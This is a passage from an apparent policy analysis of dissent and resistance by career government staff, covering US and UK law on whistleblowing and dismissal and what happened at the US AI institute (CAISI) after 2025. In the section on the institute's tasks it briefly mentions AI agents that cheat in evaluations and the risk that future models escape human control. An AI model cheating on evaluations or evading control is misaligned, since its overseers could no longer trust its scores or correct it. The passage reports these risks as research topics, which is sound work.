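None of the three protests reversed the policy that staff objected to. A year after the EPA letter, the agency had repealed a key rule underlying federal climate regulation and relaxed limits on industrial chemicals such as ethylene oxide, according to Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026). It has since prepared the legal basis for giving up climate regulation entirely. There is little evidence that leaders at any of the three bodies held back, though they might have gone further or faster if nobody had complained.

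Signing in large numbers did not protect the signatories much either. People sign joint letters partly in the hope that an employer can't punish everyone, but the EPA identified current employees from the 174 full names and put nearly all of them on leave. The number of signatories may have limited the later punishment, since dismissing 145 experienced staff would have been far more disruptive than dismissing 16. Anonymity was a better defence, because the agency built its list from published names and the roughly 100 people who had withheld theirs were much harder to find.

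Protest revealed who objected, and the EPA's leaders used this information to discipline people, though it had other possible uses. An administrator can use a letter from well over a hundred specialists to see which decisions his own experts think are scientifically wrong, and therefore where a court challenge might succeed, as one did against Peck's air-bag order. The names reveal much less about the employees who did not sign.

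Several EPA employees told Bogardus that the punishments were meant to silence others. The punishments probably did discourage people, but the evidence comes mostly from anonymous staff who already opposed the leadership. The NIH signatories also describe a culture of fear, although their director punished hardly anyone. They attribute it partly to a plan to reclassify career staff so that the agency can dismiss them at will. If that is right, leaders can discourage dissent just by making people easier to fire. Under O'Leary's theory, the EPA's response could even lead to more of the sabotage that Zeldin said he would not tolerate, though nobody has shown that it has.

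The Turing staff came closest to getting something they had asked for. They complained about how managers behaved to an outside body with the power to investigate. The US signatories mostly objected to policies, and sent their objections to the people who had chosen those policies. They copied in Congress, but the president's party controlled it, and the Democrats who took up the EPA signatories' case could do little more than write letters.

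Hugh Kaufman's complaint about misused money at the EPA, which helped to bring down Gorsuch, followed the same pattern. Complaints about conduct may give outsiders more to act on than complaints about policy do. But removing a leader changes an agency's direction only if the people who choose the successor want it to change, as happened when Ruckelshaus replaced Gorsuch. The Turing, by contrast, was already promising the minister more defence work when Innes announced that she was leaving.

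## When may officials lawfully and legitimately resist?

Lee Zeldin, the EPA administrator, called it sabotage when his staff emailed him a signed letter criticising his policies. Openly criticising a policy is very different from secretly obstructing it, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the other. The law doesn't settle which acts are legitimate, because it doesn't protect officials for some honourable acts.

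### The democratic objection

Voters choose a government partly for its promises to change what agencies do. If an agency toxicologist secretly keeps a programme going after a minister has ended it, the people who voted for the change don't get it, and they can't vote her out.

Her expertise doesn't answer this objection. She may know better than the minister how many people a pesticide will harm, but whether cheaper food is worth that harm is a question of values, and her opinion on that counts for no more than anyone else's. Colleagues with similar training and politics may also share her mistakes and so fail to notice them.

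Secrecy makes the problem worse. A court can review a minister's order, legislators can question him about it, and journalists can report it, but none of them can correct a scientist's decision if they don't know about it. If she secretly delays his programme until it fails, he and the voters may conclude that the idea was bad. Nor can anyone limit secret resistance to officials with good judgement. If a scientist may secretly obstruct a minister who wants less regulation, a colleague who thinks regulation does more harm than good may do the same to the next minister.

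Some career officials also object to public criticism. Eric Rubin, a career US diplomat, thought that officials must resign before speaking publicly against government policy, because it is "inappropriate to believe you know better than the people's elected representatives". Alexandra Hall Hall quotes him in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, an article about her resignation from the British diplomatic service.

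### Three replies and a lawful but unwise order

Defenders of resistance appeal to the law, to scientific honesty, or to the public's interest in hearing what experts have found. All three arguments are persuasive when a minister is lying or breaking the law. Resistance is harder to justify when an order is lawful but unwise. Suppose a minister tells a government laboratory to stop studying the long-term effects of pesticides and to help manufacturers get new products approved faster. He has the authority to do this, but the head of the research programme is convinced that people will fall ill as a result.

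Officials owe obedience to the law as well as to politicians. US federal employees swear to defend the Constitution, and their oath doesn't mention the president. Voters elect legislators too, so an official who refuses to break a statute is upholding one democratic decision against another. But the pesticide order breaks no statute, and the minister's authority to give it comes from the law, so the official's duty to the law gives her a reason to carry it out.

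An expert violates scientific honesty if she falsifies a result or signs a statement she believes is false. Hall Hall, whose job was to explain Brexit to Americans, resigned for a similar reason. She had been enthusiastic about the job but came to believe that the government wanted her to tell "half-truths" about Brexit. In the pesticide case, the head of research could not honestly announce that her studies had found no danger if they had found one. But she could end the studies without being dishonest, because the minister has changed what she works on without asking her to lie about it.

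The public's interest in inconvenient findings is a good reason to publish the studies the laboratory has already finished, and perhaps to tell legislators about the ones it has abandoned. It is a much weaker reason to continue the research in secret, because the minister's job includes deciding what public money should pay for. It even counts against quiet resistance, because resisters hide from the public what the government is doing.

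None of these replies justifies secretly disobeying the pesticide order. The head of research can argue against it, ask for other work, or resign and say why.

Some harms are grave enough to justify deception. Few people would criticise Chiune Sugihara for secretly giving visas to Jewish refugees. But those refugees were in immediate danger, and Japanese voters had little chance of replacing the government he disobeyed. A scientist who thinks an elected minister has cut the wrong research programme is in a very different position.

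Wittes (2016), in *How to Serve in a Trump Administration*, defended a milder form of resistance, in which an official carries out a destructive order in a way that achieves as little as possible. He thought this could be honourable. A diplomat told to rebuke an ambassador, for example, could invite him to tea, mention the complaint mildly and move on. Some of this is ordinary discretion, since few orders specify the tone of a meeting. But Wittes also had in mind officials who slow down deportations. Doing that covertly is hard to square with his advice in the same article to put every objection in writing and act as if one will have to answer for it publicly.

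### Four acts that people confuse

People often describe four different acts as resistance: giving unwelcome advice, refusing an unlawful order, publishing without permission, and pretending to comply. The three replies support some of these acts much better than others.

| | Duty to the law | Scientific honesty | Public's interest in findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving unwelcome advice | Yes, if the advice is about legality | Yes | Indirectly, by improving decisions |
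| Refusing an unlawful order | Yes | Only if the order requires a false statement | Only if the order would conceal findings |
| Publishing without permission | Only to expose lawbreaking | Only to correct a false official statement | Sometimes |
| Pretending to comply | No | No | No |

Giving a minister unwelcome advice is easy to defend, because he still makes the decision and is better informed when he does. Democratic control requires officials to carry out a policy, but not to believe in it. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked an essay question that asked applicants for government jobs to explain how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders. He ruled that it probably violated the First Amendment, according to AFGE (2026), a union that challenged the question.

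US diplomats can formally object to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel, by sending a memo to senior leaders, and can expect a written reply. The department set up the channel in 1971, when many diplomats were uneasy about the Vietnam War. Hall Hall cites an estimate of about ten messages a year, only a handful of which have affected policy. In 1993, Rubin and 12 colleagues used the channel to object to US policy on Bosnia. The secretary of state met them and said he had already considered their arguments. Rubin thought this was a fair hearing, but he warned that dissent can still harm a diplomat's "corridor reputation".

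Rubin was much more critical of a leaked 2017 memo against Trump's travel ban, which nearly 1,000 staff had signed. He thought the memo had confirmed the administration's suspicion that career officials were trying to thwart it. Harry Kopp, another former diplomat, argued that a memo with so many signatures is sure to leak and then becomes a political statement. The NIH and EPA letters of 2025 were political statements in this sense from the start, since their signatories made them public.

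An official who openly refuses an order she thinks is illegal gives her superiors, and if necessary a court, the chance to decide whether she is right. Refusing an order merely because it is unwise is harder to defend. The civil rights lawyers who asked to be taken off cases under Reagan found a reasonable compromise, because the Justice Department could still give them to somebody else.

Publishing without permission can mean releasing an agency's unpublished data, or using public information to comment on its policy at home. Releasing data is easiest to justify when it reveals a danger that people could avoid and official channels have failed. Leaking colleagues' confidential advice is much harder to justify, because ministers who expect leaks may stop asking for advice.

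An official who pretends to comply deceives the person entitled to direct her, and nobody can check whether her judgement was sound. Most of the officials O'Leary calls guerrillas did this in some form.

### Speech and whistleblowing in the United States

The US Constitution protects a government expert's advice to her superiors less than it protects her letters to a newspaper. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, warned his superiors in a memo that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements, and said they later punished him for it. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

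When public employees speak as private citizens about a matter of public concern, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. Under the Garcetti rule, the Constitution does not protect employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. A government chemist therefore has no constitutional protection if her superiors punish her for warning about a solvent in an official report. She may have some if she makes the same point in a letter she writes at home. The Supreme Court left open whether the rule applies to academic research and teaching, so the position of government scientists who publish papers is uncertain.

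Congress has filled part of this gap. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, strengthened in 2012, an agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This applies even if reporting such things is part of her job. She can go to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

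Disagreement with a lawful policy counts as whistleblowing only if the employee reasonably believes the policy involves one of these wrongs or dangers. The head of pesticide research could try to use this exception, but she would need evidence of a specific danger. A general belief that less research leads to more illness would probably not be enough.

Federal law also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. In other cases, agencies generally expect staff to obey first and complain later, so an employee who is wrong about the law takes a serious risk. Pretending to comply has no legal protection.

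These rights offer less protection if the people who enforce them are not independent. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, and the Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) explain in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that the president can now remove the board's members at will. The administration has also removed job protections from the lawyers who draft the board's decisions. An expert who claims the president's appointee punished her may therefore have to take her case to people the president can dismiss.

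### Probation and Schedule Policy/Career

A US agency normally needs a good reason to dismiss an established career employee and must give her notice, and she can appeal. Probationary employees have few of these rights, although the whistleblower laws cover them. Probation usually lasts one year, or two in some jobs.

In early 2025 the government dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees. That September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered agencies to correct the employees' records. The government appealed. In August 2026 its lawyers told the appeals court that the workers were "simply out of luck", as Law360 reported in *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. AFGE, which brought the case, was still waiting for a decision that autumn.

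Schedule Policy/Career is a new category of career jobs without the usual protection against dismissal. It covers posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Trump created an earlier version, Schedule F, in October 2020. Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it on the first day of his second term. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), issued rules that took effect on 9 March 2026. On 3 June, Trump ordered agencies to move the first employees into the schedule.

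Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), relies on the democratic objection. It describes the power to remove these employees for misconduct or poor performance as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". It also cites survey evidence that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct. That is a good argument for simpler dismissal procedures, but not for letting an agency dismiss a competent employee at will.

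The first group included about 8,000 people, far fewer than the 50,000 the government originally estimated. Bednar (2026) reports in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* that 97% of the posts are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. He suspects the administration began with posts that are easy to defend in court and will add others later. The list already includes some scientists, such as epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

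At NIST, the parent of the US AI institute, the order covers only four kinds of policy adviser post and no research posts, so most of the institute's technical staff are probably outside the schedule for now. But the administration has interpreted the category broadly, including jobs that involve "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Many scientists who comment on draft guidance would fit that description.

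Whistleblowers in the new schedule also lose their outside investigator. Defense One (2026) reports that their complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the Office of Special Counsel. OPM has written a model anti-retaliation policy for agencies to adopt, but employees must still rely on lawyers who work for the agency they are accusing.

Several unions and campaign groups have sued. In the Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Congress intended the phrase about policy-making posts to cover only political appointees. They also say the government can't take away employees' existing protection without notice and a hearing. In August 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. In October the plaintiffs asked to submit statements from seven affected employees under pseudonyms, according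 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record. By the end of that month the judge had not ruled on whether the schedule is lawful.

The administration also claims that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss some officials regardless of what Congress has enacted. The appeals board has accepted this theory, but several trial judges have not. Judge Jesse Furman found such dismissals unlawful in October 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). The theory applies to officials with significant legal authority, so it puts prosecutors at more risk than laboratory researchers.

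### The Civil Service Code and the law in Britain

British civil servants work under a code with four core values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gave the code a statutory basis. The code supports giving unwelcome advice, because it forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts. It also rules out most quiet resistance, because once ministers have decided on a policy, officials must not frustrate it by failing to take the action it requires.

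A civil servant who thinks an instruction breaches the code can complain to her managers and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. Jill Rutter, a former Treasury press secretary, told Hall Hall that officials need not agree with every policy but must be able to implement it. Those who can't may ask for a transfer or leave. Jonathan Jones, the government's top lawyer, resigned in September 2020 over a bill that a minister admitted would break international law.

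The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health, safety or the environment, among other things, if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. Workers who go to their employer or a regulator qualify more easily than those who go to the press. Unlike the US act, the British one has no separate category for gross mismanagement or waste, so someone who simply thinks a policy is foolish has even less chance of protection.

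The 1998 act does not cover disclosures that are crimes. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many unauthorised disclosures about security, intelligence and defence a crime, and the accused can't defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know. When a technical body turns towards national security, its staff may therefore handle more information that they can't lawfully reveal.

Civil servants also need permission to publish or speak publicly about their official work. Human rights law gives them some freedom of expression but allows the government to impose proportionate limits. A public letter like the EPA employees' would probably break the British rules even if the signatories wrote it at home.

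British officials may have more opportunity than American ones to argue before political leaders decide. Hall Hall, who also spent two years in the US State and Defense Departments, found that British managers encouraged junior staff to speak up in meetings. American career officials could suggest improvements to a policy, but their superiors did not expect them to challenge it seriously until they became senior. This is one diplomat's impression from the early 2000s, and technical agencies may differ.

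### Why staff of a new technical body are more exposed

Nearly everyone at a new agency is a recent recruit. The US and UK governments launched their AI institutes in late 2023, so hardly anyone had worked at either for two years when politicians renamed them in 2025. Americans who had joined the government within the past year were probably still on probation. British employees normally need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal, unless they were dismissed for whistleblowing. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to reduce this period to six months in January 2027.

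Technical bodies also often hire specialists for fixed terms. When a US agency lets a term appointment expire, this does not legally count as a dismissal, so the employee usually has nothing to appeal. In Britain it does count as a dismissal, but an employee must have worked for the employer long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. In both countries a manager can get rid of a critic by waiting for her contract to end, and the critic would struggle to prove that her criticism was the reason. Staff who hope for a renewal therefore have a motive to keep quiet.

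The lack of a statute may matter most. When Raymond Peck rescinded the air-bag rule in the 1980s, insurers could challenge him because Congress had given NHTSA a legal duty to set safety standards. Both AI institutes, by contrast, began as executive decisions. If no statute requires a body to test for a particular danger, a minister can usually end the tests without breaking the law. An employee who refuses to stop testing can't claim the order was unlawful, and one who tells the press has usually revealed only a lawful policy decision. Most redirections of such a body will therefore be lawful even when they are unwise, and staff who do more than argue internally or resign will have little legal protection.

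## What did staff at the US AI institute do after the change of administration?

Staff with little legal protection can still threaten to leave. Some people at NIST, the US institute's parent agency, reportedly did so in March 2024, ten months before Donald Trump returned to office. However, they were objecting to a new colleague rather than a politician.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that scientists and other staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had threatened to resign because the Biden administration was about to give Paul Christiano a senior post at the AI institute. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on alignment, getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He also had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. Those who objected reportedly feared that these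 ties would compromise the AI institute's objectivity.

The evidence for the threat to resign is thin. It came from at least two anonymous sources, and it is not clear how many people they were speaking about. The commerce secretary appointed Christiano as head of AI safety the following month, and no resignation over it is publicly known. The story is decent evidence that some NIST staff were angry, but not that any were ready to resign. An anonymous threat also gives staff little leverage, since the secretary could not tell how many people she might lose.

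The episode suggests that NIST's staff did not all want the same things from the institute. Anyone who thought Christiano's worries were unscientific may have been pleased when politicians later told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks".

### Who left, and whether they chose to

Nearly everything known about departures after the change of administration concerns people at the top.

| Who | When | Kind of departure |
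|---|---|---|
| Laurie Locascio, director of NIST | Around January 2025 | Choice |
| Elizabeth Kelly, first director of the institute | February 2025 | Apparently choice |
| Collin Burns, named as director of the institute | April 2026 | Removal |
| Chris Fall, director of the institute | July 2026 | Officially choice, but the reason is unknown |
| Other institute staff | By November 2026 | Unknown |

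Locascio left to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body. She had arranged the move before Trump took office, so she wasn't reacting to anything he did afterwards.

Kelly announced her departure on LinkedIn about two weeks after the inauguration (Insurance Journal, 2025). In her year as director, the institute had reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Nothing suggests that anyone forced her out. But she had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, and people with that background usually leave when the other party wins. She later took a job at Anthropic.

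Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the post within days of getting it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

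The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

These accounts may describe the same few days, since a new employee can still be in onboarding four days into a job, but they conflict over who ended the appointment and why. The department's account doesn't explain why the department changed its mind about someone it had just picked. The *Post*'s account does, although it is odd that the White House found out so late about a job that Burns listed on his LinkedIn profile. Perhaps Commerce had not consulted the White House. Burns did not choose to leave in either account, so his case does not count as exit.

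Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. He left the post after about three months. Two sources told the Daily Signal that he had resigned, and the Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

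According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But when the department announced the appointment in April, it called Fall "the next Director" and did not say the post was temporary. A search that began before he resigned would be consistent with either the official's account or a decision to replace him.

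Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that Fall had resigned, and later in the same letter that the White House had reportedly "ousted" him (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The articles about the institute that Khanna cites for the second claim describe events before Fall left, so they can't support it.

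Fall resigned about six weeks after White House officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its test results. Nobody has produced evidence that he objected to the instruction, and if he left in protest, he did not say so publicly.

All four of these people owed their posts to political leaders, so none was a career expert in the usual sense. The Associated Press reported that some of the institute's ordinary staff had left, but gave no number or reasons, in a story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute could have lost several of its best researchers in protest, or it could have had the normal turnover of a small office whose staff are in demand elsewhere.

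### The mass dismissal that spared technical staff

In February 2025 the institute seemed likely to lose most of its staff at once. The new administration was dismissing recent hires across the government, and Fortune (2025) warned that this might end the institute because most of its employees were still on probation. Lawfare, a legal and national security website, reported that Trump planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST and cited a warning that the cuts could "gut" the institute.

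In March Axios reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that subsidise American semiconductor factories, and none were technical staff. The figure of 497 is not the number of people who lost their jobs.

Axios did not give a full breakdown, so some of the other 31 may have been administrators at the institute. The count also leaves out anyone who accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. Still, the institute's technical staff apparently kept their jobs through firings that many observers had expected to destroy it. Anyone who left that spring probably chose to, but a researcher who had read for weeks that she was about to lose her job had good reason to look for another, whatever she thought of the new policy.

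### Who stayed, and with how much money

Christiano stayed at the institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes him as still its head of AI safety and credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Two sources familiar with the institute's work said it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden. Transformer is sympathetic, since its main funder also pays for AI safety research, but it was critical of the institute's influence and had no obvious reason to flatter its staff.

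The man whose arrival had reportedly led colleagues to threaten to resign was still at the institute after the president changed and the institute was renamed. He presumably had excellent job offers, which can draw away even a committed official. His reasons for staying are not public, but he may have stayed because he could still do work he cared about, or because no company could give him the same position inside government.

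The institute is small enough that losing one experienced evaluator could delay a whole line of testing. It receives $10 million a year from Congress, and in 2026 it also had half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total budget of about $15 million. Its British counterpart has several times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

In June 2026, a House committee took up a bill that would write the institute's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reported that legislators had wanted to add more, but House rules did not allow them to go above that amount. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST, perhaps to another office in the Commerce Department. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million.

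The institute would be harder to redirect if its role were written into law. For now, even the companies whose models the institute's staff test are free to ignore the staff.

### The tasks before and after June 2025

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported. But the institute had never been able to limit innovators, because its agreements with companies were voluntary and its guidelines were advice.

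The institute's name apparently changed more abruptly than its work. A few days before the renaming, the administration had been planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One source who had seen an early draft of the announcement said it gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The word "safety" came out of the name at a late stage, but there is no sign that the institute's responsibilities were entirely rewritten to match.

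| | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure and counter the risks of increasingly powerful AI | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| American models | Test them before release under voluntary agreements | Test them under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security |
| Guidance | Draft guidelines for developers | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary standards |
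| Rival countries' models | Not a prominent task | Compare them with American models and look for security flaws and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Cooperate with their AI safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The institute's older tasks appear in NIST's list of its past work, which includes draft guidelines, a meeting of an international network in San Francisco, and a joint test with the UK institute of a model that had not yet been released. The new tasks come from the Commerce Department's announcement. SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, reproduced part of it. Texas Border Business published the items on foreign regulation, along with a promise that the institute would remain inside NIST.

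The international role changed most. Staff who had organised meetings with other countries' safety institutes now had instructions to protect American companies from those countries' rules. The new instructions changed much less for staff who tested models for dangerous capabilities. They still had voluntary agreements to work under and the same kinds of test to run.

It is less clear what "demonstrable" rules out. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model writes working attacks on computer systems by giving it systems to attack. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape human control, which is the kind of risk Christiano is known for studying. But the two kinds of research overlap. The institute's research blog, which NIST features on the institute's official page, includes an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. A safety researcher might study cheating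 because it shows that a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Her superiors might want the same study because cheating inflates a model's score and makes comparisons between American and Chinese models unreliable.

### The evaluations that staff carried out

The institute was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. But it kept testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

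The institute's most visible work was on Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported shortcomings and risks. It published another, of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd praised this research for finding serious security vulnerabilities and so helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

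Staff needed no courage to publish the DeepSeek reports, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already assigned the institute to study Chinese models and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The reports used a safety institute's methods to serve an administration that wanted to win a technological race, and both the staff and the administration could be content with them.

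The institute continued its work on American models less publicly. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force, but the institute had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Under these agreements, companies often hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and some of the testing can be classified.

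NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that staff had completed "more than 40" evaluations by the time it was published, including some on unreleased models. This is the only published measure of how much testing they had done.

The 40 evaluations are those the institute had completed. It has published far fewer, and it could hardly have released results for models that companies were still keeping secret. NIST also gave no starting date for the count. The institute was already testing models in 2024, so some of the 40 probably date from Biden's presidency. The figure shows that a small staff had done a lot of work, but not whether they did more or less of it after Lutnick changed their instructions.

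By the time of these agreements, the administration's views had begun to shift. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and had at first given it only to about 40 organisations. The White House was considering more oversight of such models. It needed people who knew how to test them, and some of those people were still at the institute because nobody had dismissed them a year earlier.

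The administration was not consistent about this, however. Within a week of the announcement, the Commerce Department removed its web page about the new agreements. The link led to an error message for a time, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and later to the institute's own site. The department has not explained why.

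### How much the testing influenced decisions

That summer the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because it was worried about their use in cyber-attacks. It lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. The institute's staff could inform this kind of decision, and they seem to have tested one of the models only days before the restrictions took it offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

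Transformer concluded that the institute's findings had little effect on the decisions. It attributed them to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Anthropic did use the institute's work. It said that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public can't check the company's summary against the government test itself.

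Johnson describes the institute more favourably in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. He calls it a key hub for assessing threats from AI and says the White House had come to rely on its work to judge which new models were significantly more capable than existing ones.

Both accounts could be right, because officials can value a test and then decide on other grounds. But some independent evidence suggests that the institute was contributing less than it might have. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. The American evaluators may have found flaws the companies did not mention, or they may have had too few people to look for them.

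For the experts who stayed, this matters more than the institute's name. If they stayed to influence policy, they may have been caught in Thomson's effectiveness trap.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models, an instruction that staff could not treat as a mere change of wording. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s article, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works for the White House, not the Commerce Department.

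The pause was supposed to last while the government put into effect an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well models could carry out cyber-attacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

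There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone do the same, and officials were reportedly worried about cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Those risks are a reason to leave out dangerous details, but a less convincing reason to stop publishing altogether, since a report can give a model's overall performance without explaining how to repeat an attack.

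Rivalry inside the government may also have contributed. According to the *Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group of agencies work that the institute was already doing. Staff could therefore have displeased the White House while following their own department's wishes.

Under the instruction, testing was expected to continue internally. As far as anyone can tell, staff complied. They kept evaluating models but mostly stopped telling the public what they found. Leaking the results would have been risky because many would have contained companies' confidential information, which federal law forbids officials to disclose.

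The public record has at least two apparent exceptions. NIST's list of the institute's news includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. In July the institute and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop and carry out cyber-attacks.

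Both assessments concern Chinese models. The simplest explanation is that the pause applied mainly to American companies, whose models the new order was about, and that the administration was still willing to publicise the faults of their Chinese competitors. Or officials may have approved these two reports as special cases. The British government's part in the Kimi K3 assessment may have made it harder to suppress, since the UK institute could have published its own results. No official has publicly explained the rule, and the Associated Press still reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

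Even the institute's evaluations of Chinese models had become narrower, according to Khanna. In his letter of 13 August he cited press reports that the institute no longer published findings on whether these models spread propaganda or censored their answers. The Action Plan had specifically called for this work, but it called for publication only "as appropriate". That leaves the decision to officials, so not publishing the findings probably didn't breach the plan. It is not clear whether staff had stopped running these tests or were withholding the results.

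### Who objected in public

The public objections to the halt to publication came from outside the institute. Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should have a part in testing, but argued that it could work alongside the institute. He wrote that published results were useful to other researchers and companies, and asked only that publication be allowed "to the extent possible".

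Khanna was more combative, asking Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the deletion of the web page and the block on publication. He also asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and wanted answers by 1 September. OpenAI had also called for a stronger institute in early June, shortly before the pause became public.

A Republican senator, a progressive Democrat and one of the companies whose models the institute tests are unusual allies, which suggests that the institute's work had support well beyond the people who did it. However, none of them could reverse the instruction, and it was apparently still in force in November.

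No protest letter by the institute's staff has become public. Staff had good reason to be careful after what happened to the EPA's signatories, and the office was so small that even a few signatures would have identified much of the technical team. They may also have thought a letter unnecessary, since members of Congress were already making their case. Some of the unnamed people who spoke to the *Journal* could have been staff, but they could equally have been political appointees who had lost an argument.

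The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people who still worked at the institute. This is slight evidence that staff feared punishment, or that their former colleagues thought they should.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The institute's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, dates from the late summer or autumn of 2026. Khanna still used the old name in August, and Reuters was using the new one by 12 October. The Associated Press wrote in November that the old name had been in use "until recently".

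The institute probably got its new name around the end of September 2026. NIST's web page on its artificial intelligence work, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its last recorded revision on 30 September 2026 and now uses "super intelligence" throughout. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The institute's new name follows the president's preferred term for AI.

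This renaming had even less to do with the work than the first. The official list of tasks is almost the same as the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so it would have given evaluators no reason to change what they did. The older list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the new one refers more vaguely to NIST staff.

### Answering to the White House

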